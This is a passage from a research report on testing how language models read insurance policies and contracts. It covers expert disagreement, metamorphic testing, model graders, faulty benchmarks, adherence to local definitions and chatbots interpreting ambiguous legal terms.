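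However, guidance can produce agreement without making the document any clearer. If an insurer told its handlers to treat a weekly visit as occupation, they might agree every time, but the policy would be as vague as before and a customer could still dispute the reading.

Experts also make plain mistakes. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes, which other researchers had used as reference answers, with transcripts of the consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one material way, with an average of 10.7 differences per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common type, and a concise note can properly omit some facts, so these counts partly reflect a strict standard. Other differences were clear misreadings, such as one in which "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

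### Keeping the range of opinion

If seven out of ten handlers treat the house with the weekly visitor as occupied, the tester can record the split instead of declaring the majority right. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) gives a statistical basis for this. It allows each person to have a different, equally defensible view of the right answer, and separately estimates how reliably people express their views.

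The three dissenting handlers may have made a mistake, however. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) notes that real differences of interpretation are hard to distinguish from careless labelling. One way to tell them apart is to ask the handlers for their reasons. A handler who refuses the claim because nobody slept in the house is interpreting "unoccupied", but one who cites a 14-day limit that isn't in the policy has made an error.

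It is also unclear how to score a model when experts are split. A good answer should mention the main reasons on each side, so the split is better used to collect those reasons. A common method instead compares the distribution of the model's answers with that of the experts. A model could match the handlers perfectly by answering "occupied" seven times out of ten, never with any qualification, but every customer would then be told that an open question is settled.

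Nor does a majority of experts decide what a policy means in law. Because the Financial Ombudsman Service tends to favour the customer when a word is undefined, a minority reading that helps the customer may matter more than the majority's. (Surveys of how people understand insurance wording, which the section on ambiguous terms covers, produce splits of the same kind.)

### Comparing the answers to related questions

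A metamorphic relation lets a tester find errors without knowing the right answer to any single question. Write f(x) for the model's answer to an input x. The relation then has the form

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

which means that whenever two inputs are related in a certain way, the two answers must also be related in a certain way. If they aren't, at least one of them is wrong.

Some relations require the answer to stay the same when an irrelevant detail is added, such as a claim for a burst pipe that also mentions that the house next door has been empty for a year. Other relations require the answer to change. For example, if the policy covers a pipe that bursts after the house has been unoccupied for 30 days but not 31, those two claims must get different answers. The tester stores no reference answer for either pair, but still has to read the policy to know which changes matter.

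Relations can also test a vague term on which experts disagree. Nobody can say exactly how many visits make a house occupied, but more visits can't make it less occupied. If a model accepts a burst-pipe claim when a neighbour visited monthly but refuses an otherwise identical claim when the neighbour visited weekly, it has made an error, however many visits occupancy requires.

The method can miss a model that is consistently wrong. For example, a model that answers "not covered" to every question satisfies every relation that requires the answer to stay the same. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes a relation as a necessary condition for correctness, so meeting it does not show that the answers are right.

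In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 earlier papers, implemented 36 of them, and ran 561,267 tests on three models that are now well out of date. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and identifying how two things in a text are related. On average, the models violated the relation in 18% of tests, but the rate ranged from almost zero to 80% depending on the relation.

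The datasets came with reference answers, so Cho and colleagues could compare metamorphic testing with conventional testing. In about 27% of tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation held, so metamorphic testing missed the error. In about 11%, the original answer was right but the relation failed, usually because the model got the edited version wrong, which a conventional test would have missed.

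*LLMORPH*, a later paper by the same team (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), gives a small example of a misreading. A passage says that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question asks which features glaciers form. The passage doesn't contain the answer, and OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly replied "unknown". When the researchers added some spaces to the text, GPT-4o replied "cirque".

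### False alarms

A violation counts as an error only if the edit did what the tester intended. Cho and colleagues checked 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real errors. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty edit. One relation introduces a spelling mistake and expects the same answer, but it turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, which a model could reasonably fail to understand. In other cases the software that compared the answers made the mistake, for example by treating "unknown" and a phrase with the same meaning as different answers. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

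Repeating a test doesn't remove false alarms caused by bad edits, because every run uses the same edit. When Cho and colleagues reran the failed tests until each had run ten times, 46% of these false alarms recurred in every run, compared with 21% of the real errors.

In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) tried to remove bad edits automatically. They tested four small models they had trained to sort film reviews, news stories or software problem reports into categories. To find the word that most influenced a model's decision, they hid each word in turn and watched how the prediction changed. They then deleted or softened that word, or inserted a distracting one. An automatic filter kept an edit only if the old and new texts each appeared to imply the other and the new text read naturally.

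In one experiment, deleting the most influential word from film reviews changed the model's answer 17.57% of the time, but only 1.71% of the edits both changed the answer and passed the filter. Most of the apparent failures came from edits that damaged the sentence or changed its meaning, as deleting "superb" from a positive review may well do.

The true failure rate was probably somewhat higher than 1.71%. Human annotators agreed that 94.7% of the edits accepted by the meaning check preserved the right category, but they thought the same of 66 of the 108 edits it rejected. The check could also be lenient. One of Chen and Besenk's examples changes "a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and its reported scores are good enough to pass, although many readers would say that the reviewer's opinion had changed.

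Policies add a difficulty that film reviews don't have, because a policy's definitions can give a word a different meaning from its usual synonym. The invented clause defines "dwelling" but not "house", so replacing one with the other could change the meaning, and a model that changed its answer after this edit might be right. A general-purpose filter would probably miss the difference, so the person who checks the edits needs the policy's definitions.

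### Language models as graders

Software can check an answer of "covered" or "not covered" by comparing it with the expected answer. Answers in full sentences have to be read, and because experts can't read thousands of them, testers often use a second language model as the grader, or "judge". Judges are much better at checking what an answer contains than at detecting what it leaves out.

Fox and colleagues showed this with clinical notes of the kind that AI tools draft from recorded consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error. In 298 pairs the flawed note omitted a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it added or altered one. Eight versions of a judge compared each note with the transcript. The versions differed in whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times.

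When the error was added or altered content, the judges rated the flawed note below the correct version in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting a tie as half. For omissions, the range was 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%. The results were worse when a judge saw only one note, as it would in real use, without the correct version to compare it with. The best of the versions that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of notes without one.

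Fox and colleagues argue that omissions are hard to detect because they leave no text for the judge to examine. Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A multi-step version of this procedure flagged 24.6% of notes with omissions and 2.7% of complete ones. A single long instruction, run with more room for reasoning, flagged 36.9% and 6.2% respectively, but still missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions. Neither method worked well when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note.

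The eight basic versions ran without extended reasoning, to reflect the budgets that companies typically allow, so their results are better evidence of how low-cost grading performs than of what the best models can do. One version did better with a Google Gemini model, catching about 20% of omissions with few false alarms. Fox works at Composo, a company that uses such judges in its own evaluations.

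The weakness matters for tests of misreading because a model that misreads an exception often leaves it out of its answer. "Yes, your policy covers burst pipes" is true of most claims under the invented clause, but it omits the 30-day condition. A judge asked whether the answer is accurate may well approve it. A tester can reduce the risk by writing the reference answer as a list of points a good reply must include and having the judge check for each.

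DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, compared model judges with clinicians on whether chatbots' answers to medical questions were complete. They combined three models with three kinds of scoring guide, from a simple three-point scale to a checklist for each question, and tested them on two collections of answers. The chance that a judge would rank a complete answer above an incomplete one ranged from 49% to 66%. Even with the judges' help, clinicians would have had to review at least 90% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

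A judge and a clinician could also agree on a verdict for different reasons. When both called an answer incomplete, they identified the same omission only 24.6% of the time, and in 30.2% of cases their concerns were entirely different. For a question about weightlifting in pregnancy, the clinician marked the answer incomplete because it lacked a warning about weights falling on the abdomen, while the judge did so because it lacked a list of conditions that make exercise unsafe. A language model classified the reasons, so these percentages also depend on a model's judgement. One combination in the study appeared to do far better, at 85% to 93%, but a model had produced its "clinician" answers by applying the same checklist, so DeLucia and colleagues excluded the result as circular.

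Pakull and colleagues asked what would change if a judge replaced a hospital's experts. They tested six models that a hospital can run on its own computers, using German clinical documents that specialists had already assessed. For each type of task they then took one of the judges that agreed best with the experts:

- On summaries scored against set criteria, the judge gave a different rating from the experts 57.2% of the time.
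- On pairs of discharge summaries, it changed the winner in 41.7% of comparisons, though with only 35 pairs the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 58%.
- On letters to cancer patients, it missed 10% of the passages with serious errors, and it also raised many false alarms.

All six judges favoured text written by a model over text written by a person. They reversed between 17% and 34% of their choices when the two summaries swapped places, which is a failed metamorphic relation. Giving the judges the detailed rules used to train the human raters increased their scoring errors, but showing them examples of past ratings reduced the errors for three of the six.

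Pakull and colleagues found that, when scoring summaries, the judges' ratings differed most from the experts' where the experts were unanimous. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* appears to contradict this, since its judges were right 93% of the time when all five people agreed and about 76% of the time when there was only a bare plurality. The difference comes largely from how Pakull and colleagues measured disagreement. They compared whole distributions of ratings, so a wrong rating had no overlap with the experts' scores when every expert chose the same one, but some overlap when the experts were split. On their simpler measures, error also fell as agreement rose.

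Pakull and colleagues think judges could select doubtful texts for experts to review, but DeLucia and colleagues found no such benefit. The difference in tasks probably explains the disagreement, since the German judges looked for errors within a passage and the others looked for missing information. A tester who uses a judge should check it against experts separately for each kind of fault.

### When the test is at fault

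A failed test case can mean that the model misread the document, that the grader misread the model's answer, or that the question or its reference answer is flawed. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists sort failures into these groups. The physicists first checked whether the question was well posed and the reference answer correct, and only then judged whether the model was right. On three benchmarks built from public exercises, they attributed 148 of 152 failures to the test and four to the model.

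That proportion won't hold everywhere, because the physicists reviewed only questions from those benchmarks that one leading model had failed on every attempt, and Anthropic warns that such questions are usually broken. But an adversarial test suite tends to collect questions like these, so its builders should expect the same problem.

A trivial grading error can ruin a score. Xiao and Cai found that the scoring program for one set of tax questions deleted decimal points, so it read an answer of $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. Correcting the program raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models, though the answers were unchanged.

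Xiao and Cai distinguish unsupported reference answers from underdetermined decisions in defective questions. An answer is unsupported if the text given to the model doesn't justify it. In one case, the model had to assess a tax bill from an extract that left out the tax rates. A decision is underdetermined if the text leaves the outcome open, as the invented clause does for the neighbour's weekly visits. Neither fault shows that the opposite answer is right, so the auditor can't simply reverse the reference answer.

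Some defects are easy to find. Xiao and Cai searched for identical questions with different reference answers and found 279 groups of them in a single benchmark, PolicyGuardBench. A model that answers consistently cannot score full marks on such a test. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags suspicious questions using a statistical technique from educational testing, which relates the answers to each question to the test-takers' overall ability. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong or subjective reference answer, compared with 3% of the rest. On an adversarial suite, though, a flag may only mean that the clause is hard, so the auditor still has to reread it.

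Auditors need evidence for their corrections too. For every fault they report, Xiao and Cai identify the faulty part and its version, give a complete example, and include a check that isolates the cause and the effect on the score. They replace a reference answer only when the text supports the new one. Otherwise, they exclude the case or mark it unresolved. If only the reference answer or the scoring has changed, the tester can rescore the model's old answers. If the question itself has changed, for example to restore a missing definition, the model has to answer again.

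A faulty test can also mark a wrong answer as right, and reviewing only the failures would miss this. One scheduling task that Xiao and Cai examined allowed at most an hour between requests, but its scoring program accepted gaps of up to 24 hours. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong in a widely used collection of scanned documents, yet a model had scored 98.8% on it. If the test pages are typical of the collection, the model must have reproduced most of the wrong labels. An audit therefore also has to sample the answers that the test marked right.

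## Do models follow a document's own definitions?

A model that gets a defined term wrong may have failed to apply a definition it was shown, or it may have relied on ordinary usage because the definition was missing. These failures need separate tests. In the invented clause, "dwelling" includes an attached garage. A tester can check whether a model follows that definition by showing it the whole clause and asking about a fire in an attached garage. The tester can then delete the definition and ask the same question to check whether the model recognises the gap. The best current models almost always apply a simple definition they are given. Without it, they can give the same wrong answer every time without warning the user.

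### Applying a definition that is present

*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a set of tasks for language models, includes a common test of whether models follow redefined terms. In one item, the prompt redefines π as 462, and the model must give the first digit of π. The right answer is 4, but a model that falls back on the usual meaning answers 3. The premise was that larger models would do worse because they would be more confident in the usual meaning.

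*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested three recent models on 1,244 of these items. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them and its GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on only 63.0%. When Wu and Xiao removed the redefinitions, both OpenAI models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so the redefinitions had changed their answers.

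Applying a one-line redefinition is easier than applying a long set of written rules. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used codebooks, the written rules political scientists use to sort texts into categories. They swapped the definitions among the category names, so that the description of a rally might appear under "march". A model that follows the codebook should use the new pairing. On average, the small open model Mistral-7B did so for 3% to 13% of texts, depending on the dataset, and kept the original pairing for 21% to 56%. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B also kept the original pairing more often than it used the new one.

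Further training on labelled examples strengthened the old pairing. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the model chose the original label more often after training, by 5 to 29 percentage points, while its use of the swapped definitions rose reliably in only one. Accuracy under the unswapped codebook improved in all six. An insurer that trains a model on past claims could therefore see its test scores rise without the model becoming more likely to follow an unusual definition in a policy. Mishra and colleagues trained only small, dated models, so the effect may be weaker in current ones, but the insurer can test for it by running the same swap before and after training.

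Earlier results were also mixed. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* that models' use of supplied definitions was "neither guaranteed nor consistent". In one of their tests, GPT-4 was the only one of four models that declined to answer when the definitions were plainly wrong.

Text after a definition can also make a model stop following it. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 870 word pairs. Each instruction told the model to interpret one word as another. If "letter" means "mouse", for example, the model should complete "The cat chased the tiny gray …" with "letter". The instruction alone generally produced the redefined word, but adding one ordinary sentence, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", usually switched the preferred completion back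 to "mouse". Policies contain many sentences like this. A policy that counts an attached garage as part of the dwelling may later call it "the garage" in a clause about locks.

### "Means" and "may mean"

The wording of a definition also affects whether models follow it. Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, gave new English meanings to 150 familiar Mandarin nouns and asked nine models to translate sentences containing them. For example, the prompt might say that the word for "programmer" means "apple". The models used the supplied meaning in 75% of translations. When the prompt said "may mean" instead of "means", the rate fell to 57%, with a decline for every model.

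Most of that fall came from sentences that suited the word's ordinary meaning, where use of the supplied meaning dropped from 64% to 39%. In sentences that suited the supplied meaning, its use dropped from 86% to 75%. Relying less on a tentatively worded definition is reasonable, but it creates a risk for systems that paraphrase a policy before passing it to the model. If a summary says that "dwelling" may include an attached garage, the model may be less likely to apply a definition that the policy states outright.

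Wu and colleagues also found that models used the supplied meaning less often for common words (71%) than for rare ones (79%). Repeating the definition five times in one place did not help. Putting one copy before the task and another after the sentence raised the rate to 87%, compared with 75% for two copies together.

When the prompt told the nine models to disregard a supplied definition, they still used it in 60% of translations. GPT-5.5 used it in 29% of cases, and in none with extended reasoning on. Two Qwen models used it more often with reasoning on, in almost every case. An insurer should therefore remove a superseded policy's definitions from the model's input rather than rely on an instruction to ignore them. The experiment used invented meanings and only one sentence pattern per category, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about real policies.

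### Answering without the definition

For their main experiment, Wu and Xiao wrote multiple-choice questions whose answers depend on a local definition, and asked each question with and without it. There were four sets:

- The synthetic questions use invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Some terms are common words with a new meaning, some are invented words, and some are words used normally.
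- The contract questions come from a public collection of 510 commercial contracts.
- The Reddit questions rely on the glossaries of 35 online communities. In many gaming communities, for instance, a "tank" is a player who absorbs attacks to protect the group.
- The remaining questions come from the technical documentation of a decentralised exchange, a system for trading digital assets.

One contract question is whether a distributor must report a confusingly similar name that belongs to someone else. The distribution agreement requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the "Trademarks", which it defines as only the names listed in its Exhibit A. The similar name isn't listed, so the duty doesn't apply, although it would seem to under ordinary usage. GPT-5.6-terra got the question wrong without the definition and right with it. The capital letter hints that a definition exists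 somewhere, but nothing in the reporting clause shows how narrow it is.

On 456 synthetic questions without definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash, an earlier version than the one in the redefinition test, made the most errors on redefined common words:

| Type of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrong answers | GPT-6-astra, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
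| Word used normally | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Invented words cause fewer errors than redefined common words, probably because an invented word has no usual meaning to mislead the model. This suggests that unfamiliarity is not the main problem, and it makes "dwelling" and "business" better test candidates than obscure technical terms. GPT-6-astra's 36.5% also shows that a model can use a stated definition almost perfectly and still do poorly when the definition is absent.

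The answer keys are the weakest part of the evidence, because models drafted them along with most of the questions. Wu and Xiao had two models check 20 questions from each set against the sources. Both models agreed with the stored answer on 18 of the synthetic questions and 13 of the contract questions, but only five from the exchange and three from Reddit. One author then answered 27 of the 80 questions without seeing the keys, reviewed the disagreements, and upheld ten keys. The author judged 14 questions invalid or unsupported by the source and three borderline.

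Of the 27 questions reviewed, 17 were included because the checking models had disagreed about them, so the result doesn't mean that half of all the questions are faulty. But the faults were concentrated outside the synthetic set. The review rejected one of four synthetic questions, compared with six of nine contract questions. Wu and Xiao treat the Reddit and exchange results as exploratory for this reason. The comparison of term types relies on the synthetic questions, so it is more reliable than any single error rate for contracts.

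### Stable errors

A stable error is a wrong answer that a model repeats each time someone asks. A popular way of catching mistakes is to ask several times and look for disagreement, which misses these errors. Wu and Xiao tested this on 761 synthetic questions without definitions. DeepSeek V4 Flash first gave its most likely answer to each question, and 229 of these answers were wrong. The researchers then drew ten more answers per question, using a setting that lets the model vary its replies. In 93 of the 229 cases, all ten repeated the same wrong answer. In another 61, all ten were right, so asking again would have corrected the first answer.

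Taking the majority of the ten answers left 142 of the 229 errors (62%) in place. It left 65% of the errors on redefined common words, compared with 43% of those on words used normally. Voting removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but a missing definition makes the same error more likely in every attempt.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in questions about science and trivia. As models grew larger, errors that varied between attempts became much less common, but errors that repeated held steady or rose slightly. Extended reasoning may not help either. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models' wrong answers to mathematics and science questions with reasoning on and off. The models were wrong less often with reasoning on, but in all ten comparisons, their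 wrong answers were more likely to match across two attempts.

### Why confidence gives little warning

A warning signal is useful if it is usually higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Researchers measure this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, counting a tie as half. An AUROC of 1 means the signal ranks every wrong answer above every right one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

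Suppose a model answers each of five questions about burst pipes ten times, and the warning score for each question is the number of answers that differ from the majority answer. The two wrong majority answers score 0 and 4, and the three right ones score 0, 1 and 3. There are six pairs of one wrong and one right answer, and the AUROC is the share in which the wrong answer has the higher score, with a tie counted as half. The wrong answer that scored 4 is higher in all three of its pairs. The one that scored 0, which the model gave all ten times, ties in one pair and is lower in two. This reduces the AUROC to 3.5 / 6, or about 0.58.

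On the synthetic questions, disagreement among DeepSeek V4 Flash's ten answers had an AUROC of 0.62, and so did its stated confidence. For redefined common words, the figures fell to 0.56 and 0.46. The second is below 0.5, which would mean that the model was slightly more confident when wrong, but the margin of error includes 0.5, so it is best read as no warning at all. An insurer that sends only low-confidence answers to a person would let many of these errors through. (A later section deals with that kind of escalation.)

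The signals work better once the definition is present. Wu and Xiao also tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that outputs its own confidence score. On contract questions, Jev's confidence had an AUROC of 0.64 without a definition and 0.87 with a short explanation drafted from the contract. The explanation also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the two figures are based on different errors. Even so, a tester who checks a confidence score only on complete documents could miss that it fails on incomplete ones.

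A second model is a poor check on the first unless it receives the definition that the first one lacked. Wu and Xiao found that DeepSeek V4 Flash failed 78% of the synthetic questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong, when 29% would be expected if their errors were unrelated. Tan and colleagues found less overlap, with a second model consistently making the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where the first made a consistent error. But they counted only consistent, matching errors, whereas Wu and Xiao counted any wrong answer from the second model. The tasks also differ. Two models may have learned different facts about science, but neither can have learned what Exhibit A of a particular contract contains.

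### What the definition repairs

Supplying the source's own definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy on the 761 synthetic questions from 70% to 97%. It corrected 209 answers and made six correct answers wrong. Supplying an explanation that a model had drafted from the source raised accuracy to 95%.

Wu and Xiao also had DeepSeek V4 Flash write its own explanation of each term, given the field but not the source. With these explanations, accuracy was 71%. They corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong, because they were based on the same general usage that had caused the errors. Asking a model to define its terms before answering adds no information about the document.

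Some of the improvement could come from the model matching words, since the right option often shared words with the definition. Wu and Xiao therefore separately analysed 180 questions where a simple word-matching rule found no such clue in any of the three texts. Accuracy on these rose from 62% to 91% with the source definition and fell to 54% with the model's own explanation.

Real contracts were harder. On 1,500 contract questions, giving GPT-5.6-terra the definition raised its accuracy only from 78.7% to 84.0%. The definition corrected 163 of its 320 errors but also turned 83 right answers into wrong ones. One reason is that a contract's definition may depend on something else. In one question, the answer was in an exhibit that had been blacked out. Faulty answer keys probably explain some of the uncorrected errors, and perhaps some of the new ones, but Wu and Xiao could not measure how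 many.

Definitions helped much more on a separate set of 671 contract questions that were written more closely around them. Supplying the original wording of the definitions raised accuracy from 77.2% to 98.2%, while a drafted explanation raised it to 90.3%. The "about half" result from the larger set is therefore not a general limit on how much definitions can fix in contracts. The most likely reason for the difference is that many questions in the larger set also depended on other clauses. Accuracy in the smaller set was nearly eight points higher with the original wording than with the explanation, which is a reason to supply the original.

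It is not known how often definitions matter in everyday use. Adding them changed accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points on an existing test of judging whether contracts support given statements, and made almost no difference on a test of finding clauses. Those tests may contain few questions that depend on a definition.

### Definitions that the search misses

A definition can't help if the search component doesn't pass it to the model. In Wu and Xiao's contract experiments, the needed definition was in only 29% to 44% of the retrieved sets, depending on the search method. A question about reporting a similar name closely matches the reporting clause about "Trademarks". The definition of "Trademarks" doesn't cover reporting, so a search engine is less likely to return it.

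In *CRAwLeR*, Jalocha and Michelsen (2026) measured a related problem with cross-references in Danish and Polish legal texts. In one example, a passage states that police costs will be reimbursed "in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)". The passage answers a question about officers who fail to complete their training through their own fault, but only paragraph 4(1) mentions training or fault. The best search method placed the right passage in its top ten for 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones. Jalocha and Michelsen had filtered out questions that a plain search could answer, so these are results for hard cases. Definitions may be even harder to find, because a cross-reference at least identifies the paragraph to look up.

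Models also do not reliably report when retrieved passages lack the information they need. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models were less likely to decline to answer when given retrieved passages, even though the passages sometimes lacked the answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) cites a result in which the rate of wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no passages to 66.1% with insufficient ones.

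Developers can instruct a model to abstain when the evidence is inadequate. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes an experiment on small models in which this instruction worked well for missing evidence but not for misleading evidence. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) created misleading evidence by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. A clause without its definition resembles both conditions, because evidence is missing but the clause looks complete and points to the wrong answer. An instruction to abstain may therefore be less effective for such clauses than its results on obviously irrelevant passages suggest.

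Attaching definitions to the text before giving it to the model is safer. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) describes STARA, a legal research tool that adds the relevant definitions, cross-references and parent provisions to each provision of a statute. Wu and Xiao tried a simpler version on 1,200 contract questions, adding the definition of every defined term that their software detected. Accuracy rose from 82.1% with retrieval alone to 88.2%.

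### Designing the test

A tester can find where a model misreads a defined term by asking the same question with different text around it. The table shows this method for a fire in an attached garage under the invented clause.

| Text given to the model | Right answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The clause without its definition of "dwelling" | The result depends on how the policy defines "dwelling" | The model fills the gap with a usual meaning |
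| The clause with its definition | Covered | The model does not apply the definition |
| The clause with "dwelling" redefined as the main building only | Not covered | The model relies on a learned pattern |
| The original definition, followed by an instruction to keep the garage locked | Covered | Later wording weakens the definition |
| Whatever passages the finished system retrieves from the full policy | Covered | The search missed the definition, or the model overlooked it among other text |

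The redefined version is necessary because a model could answer "covered" without using the definition if most of the policies in its training data covered attached garages. Giving credit only when the model answers correctly under both definitions prevents it from being rewarded for this. The two versions form a minimal pair, with the same facts but a different definition in the document.

The version without a definition needs an answer option that Wu and Xiao's questions did not offer. Their models had to choose one of four answers, so the experiment can't show how often a model would have asked for the definition if it could. The tester should allow that reply and count it as correct. (A term that the policy never defines anywhere is a different problem, which the next section covers.)

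The suite also needs questions about words used in their ordinary sense. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 14.8% of those questions wrong, so only errors above that rate can reasonably be attributed to unusual meanings. These questions also show whether adding definitions makes correct answers wrong.

A long contract can yield more questions than experts have time to review. Wu and Xiao used a small open model to decide which ones experts should review first. They gave it each question without the definition, and rated the question harder the less probability the model assigned to the answer marked correct. When 6,529 contract questions were sorted into five groups by this rating, the two hardest groups held 23% of the questions but an estimated 66% of GPT-5.6-terra's errors. Some questions rated hard are difficult for reasons other than the definition, and a faulty answer key can make an easy question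 look hard. Reviewers therefore first need to confirm that the definition settles the answer.

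## What do models do when a term is left ambiguous?

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), an American appeals court considered whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" work applied to an in-ground trampoline. In a separate opinion, Judge Kevin Newsom described asking chatbots, "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?" American judges often give a disputed word the meaning an ordinary speaker would give it. They usually rely on intuition and dictionaries to find that meaning, though Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested in court that polling 100 ordinary speakers would probably be the most useful method. A chatbot could be a cheap substitute for that poll, but only if its answers match what people would say.

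In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) review the dispute that followed and test the claims behind it. Newsom argued that models learn from writing as varied as novels and comment threads, so they can offer "useful statistical predictions" about how people use words. In a later case, about whether threatening someone with a gun "physically restrained" them, he more modestly proposed using models alongside dictionaries. The legal scholars David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel also favour consulting models, arguing that a model doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, only harder to misuse than the alternatives.

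Critics reply that small changes to a question can change the answer. Jonathan Choi took five contract disputes from Hoffman and Arbel's work, had a model write 2,000 paraphrases of each, and found that the answers varied considerably. Brandon Waldon and colleagues made subtle edits to Newsom's questions and got the opposite answers. Waldon's team was looking for edits that would do this, and some of Choi's paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so neither result shows how often an ordinary user would get the opposite answer.

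Another objection, from Purushothama and colleagues, is that a model asked to define a word probably repeats what people have written about the word, in dictionaries or online discussions, rather than drawing on how people use it. If so, a judge who has already read the dictionary may learn little from the model.

### One question asked nine ways

Purushothama and colleagues tested 15 models on 138 short insurance disputes based on real policies. In one, a policy covers "car accessories" and an accident damages a satnav in the car. The models answered whether the insurance covered the loss, and they were given each question in nine versions that differed in form but not content. An earlier study had put the same disputes to 1,338 native English speakers in the United States, with about 30 people judging each one.

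The models' answers were rarely consistent. All nine forms of the question produced the same verdict in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute. The table shows how often each form led a model to depart from its most common verdict for that dispute, as calculated from the study's counts.

| Form of the question | Departed from the model's usual verdict |
|---|---|
| Is he covered, yes or no? | 9% |
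| Is he covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is he not covered? | 24% |
| Do you agree that he is covered? | 24% |
| Choose A (not covered) or B (covered) | 24% |
| Choose A (covered) or B (not covered) | 39% |
| Do you disagree that he is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that he is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that he is covered? | 61% |

Most of the worst results involve "not" or "disagree", so they partly reflect trouble with negation and are weaker evidence of how models understand "landscaping". Few customers would ask a chatbot whether it disagrees that they are not covered. But the order of two options also affected the answers, which it should not. A party to a dispute could exploit this by rewording the question until the model gave the desired answer.

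When asked the plain yes-or-no question, six of the 15 models each gave the same verdict in at least 127 of the 138 disputes, and three did so in all 138. OpenAI's GPT-4 was much more consistent than the rest across the nine forms of the question. It gave the same verdict on all nine forms in only five disputes, but on at least seven forms in 125.

GPT-4 also came closest to people's judgements. Purushothama and colleagues measured this with R², which runs from 0 to 1 and shows how much of the variation in people's answers the model's probabilities account for. GPT-4 reached 0.60 with the plain question, and the best version of Llama-70B, an open model from Meta, reached 0.52. No other model passed 0.5. With the best cut-off, chosen using the human answers, GPT-4's probabilities matched the majority view in 83% of disputes. Always answering "covered" would have matched it in 61%.

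One of GPT-4's errors looks like a misreading of a policy that covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. In the scenario, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people agreed. The question was specifically about the phrase "internal source", and a bathtub is one, so the wording may have led GPT-4 to overlook that paint isn't water.

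Eric Martínez tested GPT-4 on disputes that American courts had already decided. It agreed with most laypeople 78% of the time, or 83% when there was a clear majority, and he concluded that models track public opinion at least as well as the courts do. Purushothama and colleagues obtained a similar figure but concluded that judges should not trust a tool that is wrong in one case out of six. Both conclusions can be right, because a model could match the public better than judges do and still be too unreliable to settle a claim alone.

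These models are now old, and most had received little training beyond the basic stages. Purushothama and colleagues chose them to test the argument that a vast amount of text is enough by itself. Some of the same researchers tested GPT-5 in a 2026 follow-up. With extended reasoning on, GPT-5 was relatively robust to changes in phrasing, but its answers still did not closely track people's answers. Newer models may therefore give more consistent answers that many ordinary readers would reject.

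*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found a similar pattern in questions about what is legally reasonable. Models' answers were broadly in line with people's, but varied less. Their typical answers differed reliably from people's on 19 of the 25 questions, usually by a moderate amount, and seemed to favour governments and corporations. An insurer should check its own system for a similar bias, although judging reasonableness isn't the same as reading a policy. The Financial Ombudsman Service usually reads an undefined word in the customer's favour, so a bias towards companies would push the system's answers away from the Service's usual reading.

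### Recognising an ambiguity without mentioning it

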